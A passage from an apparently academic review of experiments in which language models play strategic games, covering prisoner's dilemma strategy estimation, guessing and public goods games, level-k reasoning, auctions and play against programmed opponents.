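| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.29 | −0.605 | −0.899 | −0.693 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.11 | −0.363 | −1.020 | −0.693 |

The fitted rate does at least as well as every alternative, allowing for sampling error. The equilibrium average does as well only for the three models that happen to bluff about two thirds of the time. Equilibrium also predicts which numbers a player should bluff with, and that prediction failed for all five models. Claude Haiku bluffed more often with a 3 than with a 1, although a player in equilibrium never bluffs with a 3.

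The quantal response formula scored no better than a coin flip for most models, but this was not a fair test of the theory because the formula still contained the mistaken payoffs from the first release and fixed assumptions about how the opponent behaves. Parameter recovery did not expose the fault because the simulated players followed the same faulty formula, so the procedure recovered λ accurately from as few as 18 games. It became clear that the estimates explained almost nothing only when they were compared with a simple bluff rate on held-out games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the estimate of λ was zero for all six models with usable data, even though they cooperated in at least 85% of rounds.

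A bluff rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had two models play against copies of themselves under three descriptions of the same rules. Claude Haiku's rate stayed between 0.58 and 0.59. GPT-4o-mini's was 0.08 with the original description, 0.67 with a formal one and 0.65 with a bare list of payoffs. Only the original description used the word "bluff", and the other two displayed the range of permitted claims more prominently, so the experiment does not show which difference caused the change.

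## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: which strategies fit

Early work described what language models did in repeated games without fitting a rule to their choices. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (a preprint in 2023, published in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 8 each and mutual defection 5, while a lone defector earned 10 and the other player nothing. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Against it, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every remaining one. It did so under nearly all the option names, payoff units and cover stories tested, but resumed cooperating when told that other players sometimes make mistakes.

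At least three rules would produce the moves that led Akata and colleagues to describe GPT-4 as unforgiving. A player using grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects and then always defects. A player using win-stay lose-shift repeats an action that earned one of the two higher payoffs and otherwise switches. This player switches to defection after the program defects in the first round, earns 10 because the program is now cooperating, and keeps defecting. A reinforcement learner that tries defection also earns 10 and keeps choosing it. Of the three, only the grim trigger player is punishing the program. If the program had defected a second time, while GPT-4 was also defecting, both would have earned 5. A win-stay lose-shift player would then have returned to cooperation, while a grim trigger player would have kept defecting.

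None of the three explains why GPT-4 defected from the first round when told in the prompt that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. Defecting is the best response to an opponent who never retaliates.

The second signature came from the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to match but prefer different options. Matching on GPT-4's favourite gave it 10 points and its partner 7, matching on the other option gave GPT-4 7 and its partner 10, and a mismatch gave both nothing. One program alternated between the options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time and scored 50 points over ten rounds, when it could have scored 85 by following the alternation. A fictitious player would do the same, because it would count each option half the time and so expect 5 points from its favourite and 3.5 from the other.

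Yet GPT-4 could forecast better than a fictitious player. When asked to predict the program's next move, it was right about the alternation from round five. But it began to alternate itself, also in round five, only when the prompt asked for a prediction before each choice. In another experiment, with 195 people, the version of GPT-4 that predicted first matched its human partners more often in the Battle of the Sexes and reached mutual cooperation slightly more often in the prisoner's dilemma.

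### Estimating the share of each strategy

Strategy frequency estimation, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011 for human players, compares named rules instead of describing behaviour. The researcher lists candidate strategies and works out what each would do after every history in the data. Players follow their strategy with probability 1 − γ and make an error with probability γ. If strategy k prescribes m of the n choices in a record, the record's probability under that strategy is

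P(record | k) = (1 − γ)^m · γ^(n − m)

The researcher doesn't know who follows which strategy, so each record's likelihood is an average over the list, weighted by the unknown shares πₖ:

LL = Σᵢ ln( Σₖ πₖ · P(record i | k) )

A computer then searches for the error rate and the shares, which must add up to one, that make LL highest.

The history below has seven rounds, with C for cooperation and D for defection. The lower rows show what each strategy prescribes after the rounds actually played.

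| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent's move** | C | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| **Agent's move** | C | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | C | D | D | D | C |

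Every strategy except always defect prescribes the same moves for the first three rounds. The opponent defects in round three, and grim trigger, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift all respond by defecting in round four, while always cooperate does not. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat first differ in round five, after the opponent has returned to cooperation. Win-stay lose-shift agrees with grim trigger until round seven, which follows a round of mutual defection. With γ = 0.1, the first four rounds have probability 0.66 under each of these three strategies. The whole record has probability 0.48 under grim trigger, 0.053 under win-stay lose-shift and 0.006 under tit-for-tat.

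If neither player ever defects, any division of the shares among the four cooperative strategies gives the same likelihood, so more such records don't help estimate each strategy's share.

Strategy shares also mean something different for language models. Among people, a share of 40% for tit-for-tat means that an estimated 40% of players use it. When all the records come from one language model, the same share may mean that the model follows tit-for-tat in 40% of its games, or that it follows a rule that is not among the candidate strategies but happens to resemble tit-for-tat in those games.

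### Fits to recorded games

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) applied the method to Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. The models played 100 games of 100 rounds in each setting, against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Grim trigger fitted Llama 3 best at every probability. It also fitted Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 best up to a probability of about 60%, above which always cooperate fitted them better.

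Random opponents make it hard to tell these strategies apart. A program that cooperates 30% of the time first defects in round 1.4 on average. From then on, grim trigger and always defect prescribe the same moves, so only the first move or two can separate them. The models also saw only the last ten rounds, because Llama 2 drifted back to full cooperation with a constant defector when it saw the whole history. If the program cooperates 90% of the time, it never defects in about a third of ten-round windows. In those windows, an agent could continue a punishment only by noticing its own earlier defections.

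Even the best-fitting strategy on the list may fit badly. GPT-3.5 did not cooperate in every round even against a program that always cooperated. Random programs do not respond to the other player's moves, so defecting in every round would have earned the most points against all of them. All three models instead cooperated more with more cooperative programs, and so earned fewer points than they could have.

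Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, used a classifier instead of a mixture. They trained a neural network on simulated players who followed one of four strategies with a 5% error rate, and it identified the right strategy about 94% of the time. They then ran it on ten-round games between language models, kept the classifications with more than 90% confidence, and added labels where a history fitted several strategies. The most common label was win-stay lose-shift for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), always cooperate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%), and tit-for-tat for Mistral Large (29.9%).

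Grim trigger was not one of the four strategies. The agent in the seven-round history above follows grim trigger exactly, but six of its moves also fit win-stay lose-shift, so some of the games labelled win-stay lose-shift may really be grim trigger. The paper's conclusion describes Llama as frequently defecting unconditionally, but the shares do not support this. The main text reports the most unconditional defection for prompts in Arabic, while the appendix reports it for prompts in English. These shares are therefore weak evidence about how any of the four models plays.

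### Asking for a move in every situation

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing histories by writing the history themselves. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described a previous round to each model and asked for its next move. They asked 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes of that round, and another 50 times for the opening move. The prompt used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 but called the actions L and R and did not name the game. The table gives the number of times out of 50 that each of four models cooperated.

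| Model | First round | Both had cooperated | Only the opponent had defected | Only the model had defected | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

GPT-4o's answers matched grim trigger, and Gemini's matched a noisy form of win-stay lose-shift. GPT-5 was also close to win-stay lose-shift, except that it returned to cooperation in 27 of 50 cases after exploiting the other player. Ordinary play would rarely have shown these differences, because these models all cooperated after mutual cooperation.

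A full set of answers also lets researchers calculate how an opponent could exploit the rule. Claude Sonnet 4 punishes a defection once and then cooperates again, whatever the opponent did in the meantime. An opponent who always defects earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, the same as the average from mutual cooperation. But if the game may stop after any round, always defecting earns more on average, because the 5 comes before the 1. With a 50% chance of stopping after each round, two rounds of defection are worth 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, and two rounds of cooperation are worth 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. Pal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same rule at every stopping probability they tried, from 1% to 50%.

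The prompt showed only one past round, so the answers could not reveal strategies that depend on earlier rounds. When the researchers showed two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 defected even after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that. Small changes in wording also mattered. Llama 3.3 often forgave when told that the game would last "several rounds", but followed grim trigger when given a probability of stopping.

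### Does the chance of another round matter?

People cooperate more when a game is likely to continue. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether algorithms do too. In its game, a lone defector earns 50 and the other player earns 12. Each player earns 25 if both defect and R if both cooperate, and the researchers varied R. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the probability of another round is at least (50 − R)/25. This threshold is 0.72 for R = 32 and 0.08 for R = 48.

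Their main subjects were simple learning algorithms, which cooperated more as R and the continuation probability rose. In an extension, copies of GPT-3.5 played each other. At medium values of R and the continuation probability, they cooperated about as often as people do, but neither parameter significantly affected how often they cooperated. Their play mostly fitted always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. In experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 did not respond to the continuation probability either, and it did not change its play in a known final round.

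Later models differ from one another. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which language models played each other and, usually, ten classic strategies. Each prompt stated the payoffs, again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the probability that the match (one repeated game) would end after the current round. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

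| Chance of the match ending after each round | 10% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

With these payoffs, grim trigger sustains cooperation only if the chance of the game ending is 50% or less, so Gemini's cooperation collapses where theory predicts. GPT-4o mini's cooperation moved in the opposite direction to the prediction. After each of five phases, the researchers gave better-scoring agents more of the tournament's 24 places. With a 75% chance of ending, Gemini grew from 2 places to 16 and GPT-4o mini was eliminated. But the researchers ran each tournament only once, and an agent's success depends on which other agents are present.

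Payne and Alloui-Cros also recorded how often each model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. After an opponent had exploited it, GPT-4o mini cooperated 16% of the time in the 10% tournament with the classic strategies, but 47% of the time in another tournament with the same chance of ending, where it faced mainly other language models. If its choices depended only on the previous round, the two rates should have been about the same. Its choices must also have depended on something else, such as earlier moves, which a strategy with a memory of one round leaves out.

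Pal and colleagues found a similar split among the models they questioned. As the chance of the game stopping rose, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 became less willing to cooperate after it had defected. Of the other three models, two did not react at all, and one reacted but did not steadily reduce its cooperation. Therefore, only some language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4, are insensitive to the future.

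### How people play against an AI partner

Strategy estimation also works for the human players in a game. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play seven matches each between March and June 2026, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 37, and the cooperator earned 0. Each player earned 30 for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection. Most participants played with GPT-5.2 and were told in the instructions that their partner was an AI chatbot. One group could not chat with it, another could chat once before each match, and a third could chat before every round. A fourth group played with another person and chatted before every round.

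People cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one chat per match and 85% with chat before every round. With a human partner and chat before every round, they cooperated in 76% of rounds. The estimated mix of their strategies also changed.

| People's strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat per match | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
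| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Punish for two rounds | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people who can talk every round reciprocate with a human and cooperate unconditionally with an AI. Unconditional defection clearly disappeared once people could chat, but the shift from tit-for-tat to always cooperate is less certain. Only rounds after a defection can separate the cooperative strategies, and these made up 16% of rounds when people chatted with the AI every round, compared with 47% when they could not chat. The increase in always cooperate is also not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.062), although the fall in tit-for-tat is, by a wide margin.

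The estimates for GPT-5.2 illustrate the same difficulty. Tit-for-tat accounted for 90% of its play without chat, 64% with chat every round and 47% with one chat per match, where grim trigger accounted for another 43%. But in all three conditions, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least about nine out of ten matches and rarely defected first. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the changing shares to the different histories that its partners created. GPT-5.2 also saw the conversations, so they may have changed its strategy as well.

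### Learning from one match to the next

A strategy such as tit-for-tat specifies how a player reacts within a match. Learning across matches means changing that strategy in response to earlier matches. When people played GPT-5.2 without chat, both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three matches and in 52% in the last three. The change came from the people, because GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in almost every match, including the early ones.

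Their payoffs gave them a reason to change. Over five rounds, the average length of a match, always defecting against tit-for-tat would earn 105 (37 once and 17 four times), whereas always cooperating would earn 150. A player can learn from this without understanding the AI's strategy, because it is enough to reinforce strategies according to what they earn over a whole match.

Fudenberg and Karreskog's model of human play treats the first round of a match separately from later rounds. It assumes that people learn from experience whether to cooperate in the first round. In later rounds, they respond only to what happened in the previous round, using a rule that does not change with experience. The model predicted people's cooperation in new data at least as well as more complicated alternatives.

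The same division would let researchers use EWA and still model retaliation. If they treat each opening move or whole strategy as one action, and the total earned in a match as its payoff, EWA can describe how a player comes to prefer tit-for-tat to always defecting.

Fitting such a model requires an agent that remembers earlier matches. Anwar and Georgalos reset GPT-5.2 before each match, and Payne and Alloui-Cros showed their agents only the moves of the current match. These agents begin every match in the same state, so δ and φ for learning across matches don't affect their choices. Gemini's population grew in the tournaments because of the researchers' selection rule, and no individual agent learnt from it.

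### Calculation or a familiar game

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most discussed games in the social sciences, and language models were trained on much of that discussion. A model that plays tit-for-tat may have inferred that retaliation protects future cooperation, or it may be repeating a well-known answer.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models calculate their moves rather than recall them. They say that random endings and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers of little use, and that the reasons models write before moving are related to their moves. In the two tournaments with a 25% chance of ending after each round, one with Gemini 1.5 Flash and one with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Gemini agents cooperated in 63% of sampled decisions where they mentioned the horizon in their reasons and in 82% where they did not. This difference does not show that thinking about the horizon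 caused the defections, since an agent facing a hostile opponent may be more likely both to mention the horizon and to defect. Experiments with hidden opponent types test more directly whether beliefs stated in such reasoning guide choices. The agents may also have recalled the advice to defect when a game will soon end, since that advice is as familiar as tit-for-tat and the prompt used the textbook payoffs and the letters C and D.

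A better test changes the payoffs until the famous strategy stops making sense. Pal and colleagues set mutual cooperation at 10, mutual defection at x, a lone defector's payoff at 10 + x and the victim's at 0, and raised x from 0 to 10. At x = 10 the two players' combined payoff is always 20, so cooperating adds nothing to the total. A player who defects earns at least 10, and one who cooperates earns at most 10. GPT-5 cooperated less as x rose and came close to always defecting at the top of the range. Claude Sonnet 4 kept its usual rule up to x = 9 and switched at x = 10 to tit-for-tat, which still opens with cooperation. Calculating from the payoffs would explain GPT-5's answers, but it explains Claude's poorly.

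When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to maximise their own points, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defected almost always. The original prompt had already stated that a player's reward was its total points. With the usual payoffs, two players who always defect earn 1 point each per round, while the models' original strategies would have earned them about 3. The models seem to have taken the added sentence as a cue to play selfishly, rather than working out which strategy would earn the most.

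GPT-5 also differed from the other four models when all five were told that a match would last exactly ten rounds. The other four cooperated to the end against every opponent. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, which is the best response to a partner that punishes earlier defections but does not anticipate the last one. Even this is not proof, since textbooks describe last-round defection too, and GPT-5's strategy was not an equilibrium at any of the stopping probabilities that Pal and colleagues stated in the prompt.

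## Guessing and public goods games: is the depth of reasoning fixed?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma every level from 1 upwards defects, so one move reveals little about how many steps a player has reasoned. The two-thirds guessing game separates the levels. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random guesses (level 0) average 50, so a level-1 player guesses 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. In a group large enough for one player's number to have little effect on the average,

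guess at level k = 50 · (2/3)ᵏ

The guesses shrink towards 0, which is the only Nash equilibrium. Solving the formula for k turns any guess into a depth: k = ln(guess/50) / ln(2/3). In Nagel's (1995) experiments, people's first guesses averaged 36.7, a depth of about 0.8, though the average combines people who reasoned at different levels.

### A level attached to each kind of game

Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that training ties a level of reasoning to each familiar category of game. On this account, a language model retrieves that level when it plays such a game and keeps to it regardless of the results of earlier rounds. If so, a learning model such as EWA would have little to estimate, because past rounds would not affect the agent's choices.

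Teo tested Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Using one family keeps the training methods roughly constant while the size changes. Teo also used five sampling temperatures, two degrees of quantisation (storing the model's internal numbers in four or eight bits to save memory), three prompt wordings, and both base models, which only continue text, and instruction-tuned ones. This gives 6 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 360 combinations.

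The agents played the guessing game once and a public goods game for ten rounds in groups of four. Each round, every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to each of the four players, so giving a token costs its owner 0.6 and earns the group 1.6. Each player earns 32 if everyone gives everything and 20 if nobody gives. Teo compared the agents with 96 people who had played the same game in St. Gallen.

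In a separate task, Teo told agents how much each of the other players would give, from 0 to 20 tokens, and asked for their own contribution. A slope of 0.5 in the last column of the table means an agent gave half a token more for each extra token from the others. The final-round figures are for instruction-tuned models with neutral wording.

| Player | Change in contribution per round | Tokens given in the final round | Response to others' stated contribution |
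|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | +0.24 | 9.8 | |
| Qwen 1.5B | +0.13 | 13.0 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| Qwen 3B | +0.19 | 11.5 | |
| Qwen 7B | +0.13 | 15.6 | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| Qwen 14B | +0.16 | 12.5 | |
| Qwen 32B | +0.15 | 8.0 | 0.47 to 0.70 |
| People | −0.91 | 3.0 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

People's contributions fell by almost a token a round, while the models' average contribution rose at every size. Contributions fell in only a few combinations, all of them 3B models with competitive wording, and the steepest decline was 0.63 tokens a round.

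Teo also varied how the game ended. The instruction-tuned 32B model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another than when the prompt set a limit of ten rounds. Smaller models and base models gave about the same in both versions. When the prompt announced the final round, the 32B model kept giving its usual amount at every temperature except one, and Teo treats the exception as noise. Teo concludes that the model responds to the general category "game with no fixed end" but does not work out what a last round implies.

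### What a single guess can show

The agents played the guessing game only once, so their guesses can indicate a starting level of reasoning but not whether it would change. Even the starting levels did not vary consistently with model size. Larger models guessed lower at three of the five temperatures, but only when the 3B and 32B models were left out. The four remaining models would fall into a given order by chance once in 24 times, which matches Teo's reported p-value of 0.042. That p-value is not adjusted for leaving out the two models that broke the pattern.

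The 32B model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, which the formula converts to a depth of 0.3. But 44.44 is also 100 · (2/3)², the result of a two-step argument. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7. If everyone sees this and guesses no higher than 66.7, the target cannot exceed 44.4. The same guess therefore counts as two steps or a fraction of one, depending on whether the researcher starts from 100 or 50.

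The 3B model guessed about 44.5 when its weights were stored in eight bits and about 0.9 when they were stored in four. By the formula, the coarser rounding raised its depth of reasoning from 0.3 to almost ten, so these guesses probably did not measure reasoning at all.

### Generosity is not depth

In the public goods game, a selfish player gets back 0.4 for each token given, so at level 1 and every higher level the player keeps all 20, whatever the others do. The response to others' contributions should therefore have a slope of zero. This slope measures conditional cooperation, the tendency to give more when others give more, so an agent with a steeper slope is further from selfish level-k play. Teo instead treats a steeper slope as a sign of greater depth.

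Depth of reasoning matters in the public goods game only if players care about something besides their own tokens. If everyone wants to give 60% of what the others give, and level-0 players give 10 tokens on average, then a level-1 player gives 6 and a level-2 player gives 3.6. Both have a slope of 0.6 and differ only in how many times they apply it.

Results from a much wider range of models also separate strategic depth from cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The models' scores for strategic depth, from guessing games and similar tasks, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

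The lack of a decline over ten rounds is better evidence for static play, but learning agents could also produce it. Suppose each agent expects the others to repeat their last contributions, and gives 5 tokens plus half the average contribution it expects from them. A group that starts at 8 tokens each moves to 9, then 9.5, then 9.75. These agents revise their beliefs every round, and their contributions rise, as the Qwen averages did. With the same slope of one half but without the fixed 5 tokens, the group would go from 8 to 4, 2 and 1.

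Human groups usually include some people who give little, and conditional cooperators respond by giving less in the next round. Teo's groups consisted of identical copies, so they lacked this source of decline. A stronger test would pair an agent with scripted partners whose contributions fall, and ask the agent each round what it expects them to give next.

Results from a version with punishment are equally hard to interpret. After each round, players could pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else. Among people, this option raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. The instruction-tuned Qwen models contributed between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens less when they had it. However, the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models punished high contributors more than low ones, so giving less was a sensible reaction for an agent that learns from its earnings. The program that read the answers also recorded unreadable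 answers as no punishment, so the recorded amounts of punishment are too low.

### Ten rounds of guessing with feedback

Kader and Lee tested six models in the guessing game, both with single guesses and over repeated rounds. They collected 100 single guesses from each model under each of several versions of the rules. The table gives the fitted τ, the average number of reasoning steps in the cognitive hierarchy model, for three targets.

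| Model | Target: 2/3 of the average | 1/2 of the average | 4/3 of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 |

Some of these estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4 in the first column runs from 0 to 4.2. Still, the drop in the last column is striking, because the reasoning is no harder. With a target of four thirds, the levels are 66.7, 88.9 and then 100, the equilibrium, so three steps are enough to reach it. Kader and Lee suggest that the models' training texts mostly discuss versions in which the numbers go down. That fits Teo's idea of retrieval, but it ties the retrieved level to the familiar version of the game rather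 than to guessing games in general. (People also did badly with this target, at 0.36 steps.)

The ranking of the models also changes between games. In the money request game, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The safe request of 20 is level 0, 19 is level 1, and so on. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reasoned furthest in this game, while o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4, the two deepest reasoners in the standard guessing game, often made level-0 or apparently random requests. A model's estimated depth in one game is therefore a poor guide to its depth in another.

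In the repeated experiment, Kader and Lee had eleven copies of a model play ten rounds together. After each round, the copies saw the average, the target and whether they had won. When the target was two thirds of the average, the guesses of all six models fell. Five models came close to 0 by round ten, while Gemini 1.5 Flash reached only about 15. When the target was four thirds of the average, the guesses of the same five models rose to about 100, even though first guesses in this version were mostly at level 0. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally converged faster.

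These results contradict static play, where an agent ignores earlier rounds, but they do not show that the models reasoned more deeply as the game went on. The table below follows three groups of identical players with a target of two thirds of the average. The first group repeats the level-1 opening guess every round. The second and third groups start each round from the previous round's average and reason one and two steps from there, respectively.

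| Round | Level 1, ignoring feedback | One step from the last average | Two steps from the last average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

Play can change a great deal while the depth of reasoning stays fixed, because the player's starting point moves. A player who never reasons more than one step is close to equilibrium by round ten. If Gemini 1.5 Flash began at 50, its fall to about 15 corresponds to only a third of a step per round.

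An agent can follow the one-step path without predicting what the other players will do. The prompt displayed the last target, and an agent that copies this number as its next answer matches the middle column exactly. To distinguish copying from prediction, an experimenter could hide the target, or change the multiplier halfway through and see whether the agent adjusts at once.

### The last round in newer models

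Affonso's experiments, reported in April 2026, cover the newest models in this group of studies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts stated the number of rounds, and the frontier models played scripted opponents such as tit-for-tat and always defect. Across the ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one and more than 54% of the time through round nine, but never in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation also dropped to zero in the last round. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

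The two Gemini models evidently took their position in the game into account, which Teo's Qwen models did not appear to do. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, GPT-5 also defected only in the last of ten rounds. Defecting only then requires just the first step of backward induction, which is reasoning from the last round back to the first. Teo accepts that models above 32B may be capable of backward induction.

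Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in round one and cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that it may cooperate for the sake of cooperation, since it still cooperated in round ten, when defection could no longer be punished. The drop to 57% may not be a response to the game ending. Across all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after an opponent defected. If 59% of its opponents cooperated in round nine, these two rates alone would produce 57% in round ten.

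An agent that cooperates for its own sake can still contribute in a round it correctly identifies as the last. The Qwen result is therefore ambiguous even if the 32B model interpreted the announcement correctly, and the prompt may have made that difficult. The example prompt in Teo's appendix describes a task of ten rounds, lists the results of two, and then announces the final round. Agents that received the prompt in this form had contradictory information about which round they were in.

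The frontier models in Affonso's study completed only one trial for each combination of game and opponent, so small differences between the models mean little, but a fall from above 54% to zero is too large to dismiss. Affonso also ran guessing games with these models but gives each model a single depth score, which does not show whether its guesses changed from round to round. The newest models in Kader and Lee's repeated guessing game date from 2025.

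### Fifteen rounds of auctions

Feedback does not always change an agent's play. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, had GPT-4o agents bid against one another in 15 rounds of sealed-bid auctions. Each bidder knew its own value for the prize, which changed every round. The prompt listed earlier bids and profits and told the agents to learn from them.

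In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. With three bidders and values spread evenly from zero upwards, the equilibrium is to bid two thirds of one's value. The agents' average distance from equilibrium was 25.2% of the average equilibrium bid in both the first five rounds and the last five. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, and bidding one's full value is never worse than any other bid. The average distance in this auction rose from 12.8% to 14.5%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

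Distance from equilibrium can be a misleading measure of learning, because the best response to opponents who make mistakes is often something else. In this first-price auction it is a fair measure. Suppose two rivals each bid the same fixed share of their values. Within the range of their bids, a bid of b beats both with a probability proportional to b². A bidder with value v therefore has an expected profit proportional to

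(v − b) · b²

which is highest at b = 2v/3, whatever share the rivals bid. An agent that consistently bids 25% too much forgoes about 22% of the profit it could expect. GPT-4o had something to gain by lowering its bids and did not do so.

The kind of feedback may explain the contrast with the guessing game, where agents saw a number that would have won the last round and would also do well in the next. In the auctions, a good bid depends on a value that changes each time, so the agent has to work out from past results what proportion of that value to bid. Only GPT-4o played the repeated auctions, so this explanation has not been tested on reasoning models. In single auctions of the same two kinds, GPT-5-mini's average distance from equilibrium was 0.2% or less, which leaves it almost nothing to learn.

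### Human expectations and the cost of playing equilibrium

People who play against language models also have to guess how deeply their opponents reason. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three, once with two other students and once with ChatGPT and Claude. The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the language models, and the share who chose 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

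Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said a language model would reason its way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize, and one expected the models to cooperate at least with each other. Some of the difference may come from practice, because every student played against people before playing against the models. When Barak and Costa-Gomes excluded the session that began with this game, the gap between the averages shrank from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant.

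GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50. The students who expected equilibrium play were wrong about their opponents but still won. With two opponents at 50, a guess of 0 makes the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any other guess below 50 would also have won.

Choosing 0 is less safe when opponents differ. If one of two opponents guesses 20 and the other 50, a guess of 0 makes the target 15.6, and the player who guessed 20 wins. In large groups of ordinary people, 0 almost always loses. Teo cites an experiment by Alekseenko and co-authors in which frontier models guessed about 18, compared with a human average of 37. In a large group with that human average, the target is 24.7. A guess of 18 misses by almost 7, a level-2 guess of 22.2 misses by 2.5, and the equilibrium guess of 0 misses by 24.7. The ideal depth against this group is about 1.7 steps. It would be far greater against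 copies of o1-preview after ten rounds of feedback, so an agent that plays well against both has to adjust its depth to its opponents.

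## Games against opponents of known reasoning depth

Researchers can judge whether an agent has adjusted to its opponent's depth of reasoning only if they know that depth. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues programmed opponents whose reasoning they could set, had people and language models play against them, and fitted competing rules to each group's choices. Mentalization means working out what others believe and intend. The paper appeared in August 2026, but the language models played between August and October 2025.

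### The inspection game

An employee decides whether to work or shirk, and at the same time an employer decides whether to inspect.

| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee works** | 50 | 0 |
| **Employee shirks** | 0 | 50 |

An employee who always predicted the employer correctly would earn 50 points a round, while one who tossed a coin would average 25, whatever the employer did.

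Every participant played the employee for 150 rounds against the same program, which played the employer. The program estimates how often the employee works and responds to that estimate. It also accounts for how its own past moves affect what the employee expects, and adds some randomness. It generally inspects less after the employee works and more after the employee shirks.

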